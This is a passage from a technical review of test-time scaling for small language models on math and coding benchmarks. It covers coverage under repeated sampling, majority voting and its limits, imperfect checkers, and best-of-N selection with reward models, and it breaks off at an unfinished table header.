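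Kazdan and colleagues tested this on the 10,000-answer logs from *Large Language Monkeys* and from the safety experiments. Their predictions were closer to the measured coverage than those of the straight-line method or an earlier fitting method by Schaeffer and colleagues. In one simulation with 64 questions, they predicted coverage at N = 1,000 from 256 answers in total, with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points with uneven sampling and 0.4 with even sampling. But the simulated difficulties were uniform, which is a special case of the Beta distribution, so the simulation met the method's main assumption exactly.

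No method can always tell a very hard question from an impossible one. If a question has p = 0.005, there is a 90% chance that 20 answers will all be wrong, as they would be for an impossible question, but a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 answers will be right. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark on which half of the questions had p = 0.3 and the rest had p = 0. Sampling all questions equally led to predictions above the true limit of 50%, and sampling them unevenly corrected the error much faster. Their real data has a similar problem, since 10,000 answers can't reliably measure a p below about 0.0001.

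### Questions that six samples miss

The same uncertainty matters for developers who drop training questions as too hard when a handful of samples all fail. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) drew six answers to each of 1,000 questions per benchmark at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, and kept the questions on which all six were wrong. They then tried six runs without random sampling. One used ordinary greedy decoding. In the other five, they overwrote the model's internal representation of the prompt's last token at one layer, for example with zeros or random numbers, and then decoded greedily.

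The table gives the results for the three small models. The last two columns count how many of the missed questions these runs solved.

| Model | Benchmark | Missed by six samples | Solved by greedy decoding | Solved by any of the six runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GSM8K | 58 | 0 | 8 (13.8%) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | MATH | 293 | 10 | 39 (13.3%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 83 | 2 | 19 (22.9%) |
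| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 287 | 11 | 42 (14.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 51 | 3 | 10 (19.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 291 | 9 | 30 (10.3%) |

One of the solved problems is to count the ways to arrange ten coloured plates around a circular table without putting the two green ones next to each other. All six of Qwen's samples were wrong, but greedy decoding and one edited run both reached the correct answer, 588.

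Zhou and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that sampling has a blind spot, because six more ordinary samples would also have solved some of the missed questions. A Beta distribution fitted to Qwen's single-try accuracy on MATH (54.4%) and its share of missed questions (29.3%) predicts that another six samples would solve about 15% of the missed questions. The same calculation gives about 23% for Llama-3.2-3B. The edited runs solved 13.3% for Qwen and 14.6% for Llama, so they may have done no better than further sampling.

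A more direct test in the same study supports the same conclusion. When Zhou and colleagues replaced one sample with one edited run, keeping the total number of runs fixed, they solved an average of only 1.7 more questions per 1,000. The study does establish that a question isn't impossible for a model just because six samples fail.

Other changes to the model may help more. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) switched off a different attention head (one of the model's internal components) for each greedy answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They report higher coverage than ordinary sampling at nearly every N on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Their method first learns from training problems which heads to switch off for a given question, so it uses information that plain sampling does not.

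### When the checker is imperfect

Without an answer key, a user needs another way to recognise the right answer, such as tests for code or Lean for formal proofs. On ordinary math problems, a majority vote often picks a wrong answer even when the right one is among the N answers.

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.1, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the user keeps drawing until the checker accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%, however many draws the user can make. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* finds that on two programming benchmarks, weaker models also produce more wrong programs that pass the tests. Extra samples therefore can't always make a weak model as accurate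 as a strong one.

The answer key of a math benchmark is similarly imperfect, because it checks only the final answer. On AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses per question would give 6% coverage, and 1,000 would give 63%.

On MATH, an informed guesser does much better because some answers are very common. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) listed the most frequent answers in the MATH training set and submitted the same list for every test problem. With 1,000 guesses, this covered 73% of the 128 problems from *Large Language Monkeys*. Every Pythia model did worse than the list, including Pythia-160M, which reached 57% with 10,000 answers. The list does have an advantage, though, because its guesses are all different, whereas a model often repeats answers.

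Even for a strong model, guessing could replace most of the later samples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems with 1,000 answers. Ten answers from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91%. Yona and colleagues suggest reporting the gain over guessing as a share of the possible gain:

$$\text{normalised coverage}=\frac{\text{coverage of model}-\text{coverage of guesses}}{1-\text{coverage of guesses}}$$

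For the 70-billion-parameter model, this is (97 − 73)/(100 − 73), or about 89%. For the Pythia models, it is negative.

Yona and colleagues also read ten of Pythia-12B's solutions with correct final answers, and the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one, two cyclists ride towards each other from 13 miles apart, and the question asks how far one of them rode. The model wrote 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and was marked correct because the answer is 5 miles.

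Guessing matters less when a model is reasonably good at the task. Brown and colleagues checked 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K problems that had been marked correct, and found valid reasoning in 96. Six had flawed reasoning, and the other three matched a wrong answer in the answer key. The 70-billion-parameter model never produced that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so the error in the key gave the smaller model higher coverage.

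Drawing more samples doesn't eliminate right answers with flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with human grading of the full solutions and found a gap between them at every N. On AIME, general-purpose models produced more of these flawed solutions than models specialised in mathematics did.

Human grading is too slow for thousands of answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if it is correct and another language model approves the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues applied this measure to two generations of models, with 64 answers per question. It lowered coverage by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 but only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

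The judges behind this apparent large improvement in reasoning were poor at finding errors. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted 98% of the solutions both before and after the change. It accepted 34% when the researchers changed only the final answer, and 54% when they replaced the right value with the same wrong one everywhere it appeared. The judge was mostly checking whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed. Nobody checked each altered number by hand, so some may not have mattered to the solution. Even so, approval from such a judge is weak evidence that a correct answer came from sound reasoning.

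## Choosing an answer by majority vote

Majority voting needs neither an answer key nor a second model. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 under the name self-consistency, and their early results came from models far larger than those considered here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 answers raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%. More votes improve accuracy on some questions, but on others every added vote makes a wrong answer more likely to win, so the guide's claim that accuracy improves steadily with more votes does not hold for every question.

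### Counting the votes

The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the final answer from each branch.
2. Group answers that are equal, such as 0.5 and 1/2.
3. Return the answer with the largest group.
4. If several groups tie for the largest, use a fixed rule to choose one.

Suppose five branches for the cookie problem end in 6, 8, 6, 12 and 4. The vote returns 6, with two of the five votes. Despite the name "majority vote", the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. Requiring more than half of the votes would lose many correct answers. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, compared the two rules on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, and the ordinary vote scored higher by a median of 5.8 points.

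When answers tie, Gui and colleagues choose among them at random, while Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, use the total log-probability of the branches behind each answer. With random tie-breaking, a vote between two branches is no more accurate than a single branch, so voting only starts to make a difference with the third. If each branch is right with probability p, a two-branch vote is right when both are right, and half the time when only one is, so its accuracy is p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p.

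The extraction step can affect measured accuracy more than the number of votes does. Gui and colleagues extracted answers from stored MATH-500 outputs of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in two ways. With a mathematical parser, voting accuracy was 54.9%. When they accepted only the contents of the last \boxed{} command, 36.5% of the outputs had no usable answer and voting accuracy fell to 37.4%.

Evaluators also need a rule for branches without a usable answer. They can exclude these branches from the vote, or count them all as votes for a single wrong answer, which can then outvote the right one. On an older set of logs in which 22.6% of outputs were invalid, this choice changed accuracy by up to 49 points.

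### When the right answer wins

Consider a question with two possible answers, where each branch is right with probability p. Three votes return the right answer if at least two branches reach it:

$$\Pr(\text{vote correct}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each independent sample is correct with probability p, the majority of three samples is correct with probability 0.648 when p = 0.6 and 0.352 when p = 0.4. Voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. With 101 samples, the probabilities become about 98% and 2%.

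Most math problems have many possible answers, so the right one can win the vote even if the model gives it less than half the time. With enough votes, the right answer wins if the model gives it 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, but loses if the model gives it 30% of the time and a single wrong answer 50% of the time.

Even a small vote is more accurate when wrong branches give different answers. If p is again 0.4 but no two wrong branches ever agree, at least two of three branches are right with probability 0.352, and the vote returns the right answer. Exactly one is right with probability 0.432, which leaves a three-way tie that the right answer wins a third of the time. The total probability of a right answer is therefore 0.496, compared with 0.352 when all wrong branches agree.

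Gui and colleagues give a more extreme example. A log holds 20 answers to one question, eight of them correct, and the evaluator draws nine of the 20 at random to vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

A log that marks each answer only as right or wrong is enough to compute coverage but not voting accuracy, which also depends on which answers match. If the log records how often each distinct answer occurs, Gui and colleagues' method gives the exact average voting accuracy over every possible group of N answers.

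### The limit set by the most common answer

Suppose the model gives answer a to a question with probability q(a), and one answer a* is more probable than all others. As N grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches its probability, by the law of large numbers. The vote therefore returns a* almost every time. If a* is right, accuracy on the question tends to 1, and if a* is wrong, it tends to 0. Averaging over M questions with correct answers c_i gives

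$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\text{accuracy}(N)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[a_i^*=c_i]$$

The modal ceiling is Bay and Yearick's name for the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The name comes from "mode", the statistical term for the most common value.

How many votes it takes to get near this limit depends on γ, the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a simple bound. For any rival answer, count +1 for each vote for a*, −1 for each vote for the rival and 0 for any other vote. The average is at least γ per vote, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the total comes out at zero or below. Adding up these chances for all rivals gives

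$$\Pr(\text{vote returns } a^*)\ \ge\ 1-(A-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

where A is the number of possible answers. With ten possible answers, 65 votes guarantee a 95% chance of returning a* if the gap is 0.4. If the gap is 0.1, the guarantee takes 1,039 votes. The bound is cautious and fewer votes usually suffice, but the dependence on the gap is real. Halving it takes about four times as many votes.

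The accuracy curve for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions can therefore rise and then fall. In the invented benchmark below, every question has two possible answers. The model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half.

| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 42.5% | 66.1% |
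| 9 | 98.0% | 37.9% | 67.9% |
| 25 | >99.9% | 30.6% | 65.3% |
| 101 | >99.9% | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

The gap is wide on the easier questions, so nine votes are enough to get nearly all of the possible gain. The harder questions have a narrow gap, and their losses appear at higher vote counts. With 101 votes, the benchmark score is lower than with a single answer.

Lingjiao Chen and colleagues described this effect in 2024. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) extends their analysis of two-answer questions to every possible spread of difficulty and shows that some spreads make the curve change direction infinitely often. Testing a few values of N therefore can't rule out a later reversal.

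### The gap between coverage and voting

Bay and Yearick measured the limit on two public logs. One contains 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each MATH-500 problem, sampled at temperature 0.8. Single-try accuracy was about 27%. Voting raised it to 45%, while coverage reached 88%, so on more than four in ten problems the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote returned a different one.

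The result of the vote changed little after about 64 answers. The model gave the right answer more than half of the time on only 20% of the problems. The other 25 percentage points of accuracy came from problems where the right answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

The second log comes from *Large Language Monkeys*. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a single-try accuracy of 77%, voting levelled off at 87%, and coverage reached 100%. Bay and Yearick left out voting on MATH because their program looked for plain numbers and couldn't parse the boxed expressions.

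*When More Sampling Hurts* also proves that if a question's most common answer is wrong but the model sometimes gets it right, voting accuracy falls to zero as coverage rises to one. Accuracy does fall on individual questions, but the average levelled off in both logs. The paper's title therefore describes the results on some questions better than it describes the measured scores.

Bay and Yearick's advice to stop after a number of votes on the order of the "effective number of answers", 1/Σq(a)², also needs correcting. This number, which had a median of about 13 in the MATH-500 log, measures how widely the answers spread, but how fast the vote settles depends on the gap between the top two. If a model gives one answer 51% of the time and another 49%, the effective number is 2, yet it takes almost 7,000 votes for the leader to win 95% of the time.

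### Gains over a single answer

Among small models, those trained to reason at length gain the most from majority voting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports single-try and 64-answer majority-vote accuracy on AIME 2024 for several models distilled from DeepSeek's large reasoning model. *Believe Your Model* (2026) reports comparable results on AIME 2025 for two newer small models from the Qwen3 family.

| Model | Benchmark | Single-try accuracy | Majority vote | Gain in points |
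|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 28.9% | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 55.5% | 83.3% | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 62.2% | 73.0% | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 62.6% | 77.2% | 14.6 |

Scores of 80.0% and 83.3% differ by a single problem, so the table can't be used to rank models with similar voting scores. But gains of 24 to 30 points are far too large to be sampling noise.

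GPT-4o, a much larger model that doesn't reason at length, improved only from 9.3% to 13.4% with the same 64 votes. DeepSeek attributes this to voting drawing each answer independently, so that a model that can't correct its own mistakes repeats them. Independence can't be the whole reason, because the distilled models' answers were independent too. Their errors were scattered enough for the right answer to be the most common one on most problems, while GPT-4o's most common answer was wrong on about 87% of them. The ability to correct mistakes probably helps by making the right answer more common.

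Even for a reasoning model, the voting score depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Compare to Correct* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B with voting scored 69.5% on AIME 2024, 47.3% on AIME 2025 and 27.0% on problems from HMMT 2025, another student competition.

Temperature also affects the accuracy of a majority vote. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. At temperature 1, accuracy was 19.3% with two votes, 25.3% with four and 31.6% with eight. At temperature 0.6, it was 29.6%, 36.2% and 41.3%. If ties go to a random answer, the two-vote figures also estimate single-try accuracy. By that estimate, eight votes at temperature 1 were only 2 percentage points more accurate than one answer at 0.6.

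Li and colleagues point out that repeated sampling often produces the same text again. Their method instead branches at points where the model had several likely tokens, so that every solution is different. It reached 44.4% accuracy with eight votes, about 3 points more than ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6.

### Five votes against one greedy answer

When a model does well with greedy decoding, its greedy answer is the harder baseline to beat. Yang and colleagues compared the greedy answer with a vote over five samples at temperature 0.7. They tested two models of at most about a billion parameters, each at 16-bit precision and in a 4-bit version compressed to save memory. Each row of the table covers 200 problems.

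| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Five votes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
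| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Voting raised accuracy in seven of the eight cases, by 1.5 to 7 points. The last two columns show that a small net gain can hide many changes in both directions. For the 16-bit Qwen model on GSM8K, voting corrected 24 wrong greedy answers but replaced 21 correct ones with wrong answers.

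The one loss is weak evidence that voting hurts, because it comes from a single run in which voting corrected 8 answers and spoiled 14. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The 7-point gain for Gemma is more convincing, since a split as uneven as its 22 corrected and 8 spoiled answers would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

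Yang and colleagues also emphasise that an ideal rule, which uses the answer key to pick the better of the greedy and the voted answer, beats voting in every comparison. This is almost guaranteed, because such a rule can never do worse than either option.

Their data on how votes split is more informative. On 72% of problems, the 16-bit Qwen model's winning answer got at most two of the five votes. Between 80% and 90% of the spoiled answers came from such narrow wins, and in 42% to 67% of the spoiled cases the right answer was among the five. With such thin margins, another five samples could easily produce a different winner, so a five-vote score can be well above or below the model's limit.

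### When most questions get worse

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting on each question in GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A majority vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B.

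Majority voting raises accuracy more on the questions it helps than it lowers accuracy on the questions it hurts. If a model is right 20% of the time on a question and its most common answer is wrong, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 20 points. If the right answer is the most common, at 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. For Qwen, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 66.

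The share of questions that get worse follows almost directly from the low accuracy. A score of 36.9% means that the vote picks a wrong answer on about 63% of questions, and voting lowers accuracy on nearly all of those the model sometimes gets right. Voting would lower accuracy on far fewer questions for a model that solves most of a benchmark.

Strong agreement was also a poor sign of correctness on these questions. When Qwen's answers agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, lower than when its answers agreed least.

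Average scores sometimes fall as votes are added, but the measured declines are small. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), increasing the votes from 16 to 32 raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 82.6% to 84.3% and lowered its score on GPQA from 20.7% to 20.2%. Gui and colleagues found changes between −0.2 and +3.3 points from increasing the votes from 9 to 17 on 14 sets of stored answers, mostly to multiple-choice questions. For small models on math, a plateau is much better documented than a large decline.

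### Weighted votes and a worst-case theorem

A weighted vote gives each branch a weight, such as a reward model's score or the model's own confidence, and returns the answer with the largest total weight. With many branches, an answer's total is proportional to its probability multiplied by the average weight of its branches. A correct answer with a probability of 30% therefore beats a wrong one with a probability of 50% if the average weight of its branches is more than 5/3 times as large. In *Believe Your Model*, weighting raised Qwen3-4B's AIME 2025 score from 73.0% to 76.5%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 77.2% to 77.6%.

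Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that both kinds of vote can fail however many branches they use. In their setting, every answer has a true score between 0 and 1, and exactly one answer has a score of 1. Regret is the expected difference between that top score and the score of the returned answer. Let p be the probability that the model generates the best answer, and let w be the function that turns scores into weights. If the procedure returns one answer and

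$$\frac{1}{p}\ \ge\ 1+\frac{2\,w(1)}{w(1/2)},$$

then there is a question on which regret is at least 1/4 whenever N is at least (9/p) ln 4. This holds even if the weights come from the true scores.

In a plain vote all weights are equal, so the condition becomes p ≤ 1/3. The proof uses a question with a half-credit answer that is twice as likely as the best one. At p = 1/3, the model gives the best answer a third of the time and the half-credit answer otherwise. With 38 or more votes, the half-credit answer wins often enough to satisfy the theorem. If weights are proportional to scores, the half-credit answer has to be four times as likely as the best one, and the condition becomes p ≤ 1/5.

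The theorem shows that such questions can exist, but the benchmark results above are better evidence of how common they are. The theorem doesn't cover questions where the best answer has a probability above 1/3, although a plain vote can fail on those too, as in the two-answer example with p = 0.4. It also requires a unique best answer, which excludes tasks such as writing a proof, where many different texts can be equally good.

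The result for plain voting barely depends on the half-credit answer. On a math problem graded right or wrong, a wrong answer with twice the probability of the right one wins in the same way, and the loss is larger. The result for weighted voting requires the half credit, because when perfect scores give wrong answers zero weight, a single correct branch is enough to win. On problems graded right or wrong, such a weighted vote can fail only if no branch is correct or the scores are inaccurate.

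## Choosing an answer by score

A majority vote almost never returns a right answer that only one branch in a hundred reached. Best-of-N can, because it scores each branch separately, but it can just as easily return an equally rare wrong answer. Which one it returns depends on the errors in the score, and these errors matter more as N grows.

### What each score measures

An outcome reward model reads a question and one complete solution, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the training method, which comes from Cobbe and colleagues. Developers sample several solutions to each training problem, label each one right or wrong by its final answer, and fine-tune a language model to predict the label. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is therefore still labeled right. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling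 for Mathematical Reasoning* found that such solutions are more common on harder benchmarks.

A process reward model takes the same text as input but scores every step, so each step in its training data needs a label. Human graders can supply these labels, or developers can continue the solution several times from each step and record how often the continuations reach the right answer.

To rank whole answers, the selector has to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, and another common choice is to take the lowest. These methods can rank answers differently. For example, twenty steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.54, while four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 have a product of 0.58. Multiplication therefore favors the shorter solution despite its doubtful step, while taking the lowest score favors the longer one.

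Both kinds of reward model have to process every answer in full. Processing a token takes about as much arithmetic as generating it with a model of the same size, but less time, because the reward model can process all the tokens of an answer at once. The reward model's weights also take up memory.

The generating model's own probabilities cost almost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Ranking by it is the same as ranking by perplexity, from lowest to highest:

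$$\text{perplexity}(y)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Using the total instead of the average would favour short answers. The two-model test described later uses perplexity.

Self-certainty measures how far the model's whole distribution is from uniform at each step. With V tokens in the vocabulary, it is

$$\text{self-certainty}(y)=-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

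In the cookie example, where the probabilities are 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%, the token "6" has a log-probability of −0.69 and "8" has −1.39. The self-certainty at that step is 0.42 whichever token the model draws, so the choice affects the score only through the steps that follow. The calculation has to use the probabilities from before top-k or top-p sampling, because those rules set some of them to zero.

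Neither measure checks the mathematics. In Hariri and colleagues' test of a larger model, picking the most confident of 80 answers lowered accuracy by almost ten points. Repetition loops can also raise confidence. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a perplexity of 1.25. If it then falls into a loop of 10,000 tokens at 99% each, its perplexity drops to 1.03, a better score. A selector that uses confidence should therefore discard answers that reach the token cap before ranking the rest.

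Yin and colleagues combined the generator's probability with a second one, from a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to read text backwards. This model estimates how probable the question is given the answer. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, Bayes' theorem turns the combined score into

$$\log \text{score}(y)=\log P(y\mid x)-\lambda\log P(y)+\text{constant}$$

The second term lowers the score of answers that would be probable for any question. This rule beat the greedy answer in 11 of 12 comparisons across three math models and four benchmarks, and tied in the other. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it gained 0.5 to 2.8 points. Yin and colleagues compared it only with greedy decoding and a random pick, so their main results don't show how much the backward model adds to the generator's own probabilities. They estimate that scoring an answer takes about as much compute as generating one.

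### Wrong answers with high scores

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. A reward model scores every right answer at 0.9, 99% of wrong answers at 0.1, and the remaining 1% of wrong answers at 0.95. With a cut-off at 0.5, the reward model would classify 99.3% of individual answers correctly.

Best-of-N returns a right answer only if at least one branch is right and no branch has the inflated score. The probability of this is 0.993^N − 0.693^N.

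| Answers drawn | Coverage | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 80.6% |
| 11 | 98.0% | 90.8% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 49.5% |
| 400 | >99.9% | 6.0% |

Accuracy peaks at 11 answers. Further draws add almost no coverage, but each adds another chance of an inflated score. Choosing the highest score among many draws favours answers that are scored too high, even when such answers are rare. This effect is known as over-optimisation or reward hacking.

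Accuracy doesn't have to collapse like this. As N grows, accuracy approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, and a good reward model can keep that share high. But a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to that share.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K with their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose until they drew about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

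### When best-of-N is close to optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved bounds on this trade-off. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score over the answers that the model generates, with true scores between 0 and 1. If a problem is marked right or wrong and each draw is right with probability p, one of their bounds becomes

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\; e^{-pN}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

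Regret is then the chance of returning a wrong answer, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The first term falls as N grows because the branches are more likely to include a right answer.

The second term grows because the average error can be small even when errors on rare answers are large. A mean squared error of ε² allows an error of ε√N on answers with a total probability of 1/N, and N draws include at least one of these answers about 63% of the time.

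The bound is lowest when N is roughly (1/p) ln(1/ε). In the example above, ε is about 0.13, so the formula gives N = 7, while the true optimum is 11. For a harder question with p = 0.05 and the same ε, it gives N = 41, so no single N is best for every question in a benchmark that mixes easy and hard ones.

With N chosen this way, the guarantee for best-of-N is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any method based on sampling and scoring. Best-of-N is therefore nearly optimal for problems marked right or wrong, provided the user knows roughly what N to choose. Where answers can earn partial credit, as proofs can, Huang and colleagues show that the best guarantee for best-of-N can shrink only as ε^(2/3), while other methods can achieve ε.

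A proposed alternative limits the influence of very high scores. It computes a threshold λ from the scores of the N answers, then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. A setting β controls how cautious the rule is. In the invented example, β = 0.1 gives a threshold of about 0.58, and the returned answer is right 97.4% of the time once N is large enough to make an acceptance almost certain. Drawing more answers after that does not reduce accuracy.

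A plain cut-off works just as well here and avoids the harm caused by always taking the highest-scoring answer. A random pick among the answers that score above 0.5 is right 97.7% of the time, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones with inflated scores.

### The limit set by false acceptances

A cut-off turns a reward model into a yes-or-no checker. As in the earlier example of an imperfect checker, accuracy then has a limit if the user keeps drawing until the checker accepts something. Suppose this one accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A draw produces an accepted right answer with probability 0.9p and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.1(1 − p). Otherwise the user draws again. With no cap on the number of draws, accuracy is therefore

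$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}$$

The table counts a question as unsolved if the checker accepts nothing.

| Draws allowed | p = 0.3 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 17.0% |
| 20 | 79.4% | 30.6% |
| No limit | 79.4% | 32.1% |

The checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 times higher once it has been accepted. They rise from 3:7 to 27:7 on the easier question and from 1:19 to 9:19 on the harder one, and drawing more answers can't raise them further. To reach 90% accuracy on the harder question, the checker would have to accept only about 0.5% of wrong answers.

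This limit applies when a user returns the first accepted answer. A user could instead collect many accepted answers and take a vote. On the harder question, the right answer would get 32% of those votes, and it would win if no single wrong answer got more.

False acceptances matter more when a wrong answer does harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* tested this on programming problems. It used a benchmark's original tests as the checker and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the original tests lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program earned 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even though the calculation deducted nothing for computation.

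This happens because the first few attempts solve the easy problems, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. The same happens with the checker above if half the questions have p = 0.3, half have p = 0.05, and a wrong answer loses 1 point. The expected gain from another draw is 0.20 points on an easier question and −0.05 on a harder one. After six rejections, the question is probably a hard one and another draw loses points on average, so the best limit is six attempts.

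If wrong answers score zero, as on most math benchmarks, more draws with such a checker eventually stop improving expected accuracy, but they can't lower it.

### Tests of reward models on small generators

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways to choose among their 10,000 answers per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct: a majority vote, best-of-N with the reward model ArmoRM, and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 answers, the largest improvement in accuracy for any method was from 40.50% to 41.41%, while coverage rose by more than 15 points. ArmoRM was trained on general human preferences, so this is weak evidence about reward models trained for mathematics.

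Huang and colleagues compared four reward models on answers from the same generator, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters). They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew subsets. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to one sampled answer, with a budget of 8,192 answers. "Cautious" is their alternative rule with the best β.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, cautious | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, cautious |
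|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, listed as 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Using the weakest reward model to choose among 8,192 answers to a GSM8K problem was worse than picking one at random. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between reward models, since the 3-billion-parameter model gave about twice the improvement on MATH that the larger ArmoRM did.

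The comparison somewhat favours the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but left best-of-N at 8,192 answers. A smaller N might have removed much of the loss with OASST. Huang and colleagues also note that many of the differences between the two rules aren't statistically significant, as their theory predicts for problems marked right or wrong.

Di and colleagues used AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained for mathematics, to choose among answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Unlike the usual best-of-N, their version groups branches with equivalent final answers, averages the scores within each group, and returns the answer with the highest average. They also tested a combined method, which first discards answers whose share of the branches is below a cut-off. The ranges in the table cover five cut-offs between 0.3% and 1.5%.

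| Benchmark | Branches | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Best-of-N without rare answers |
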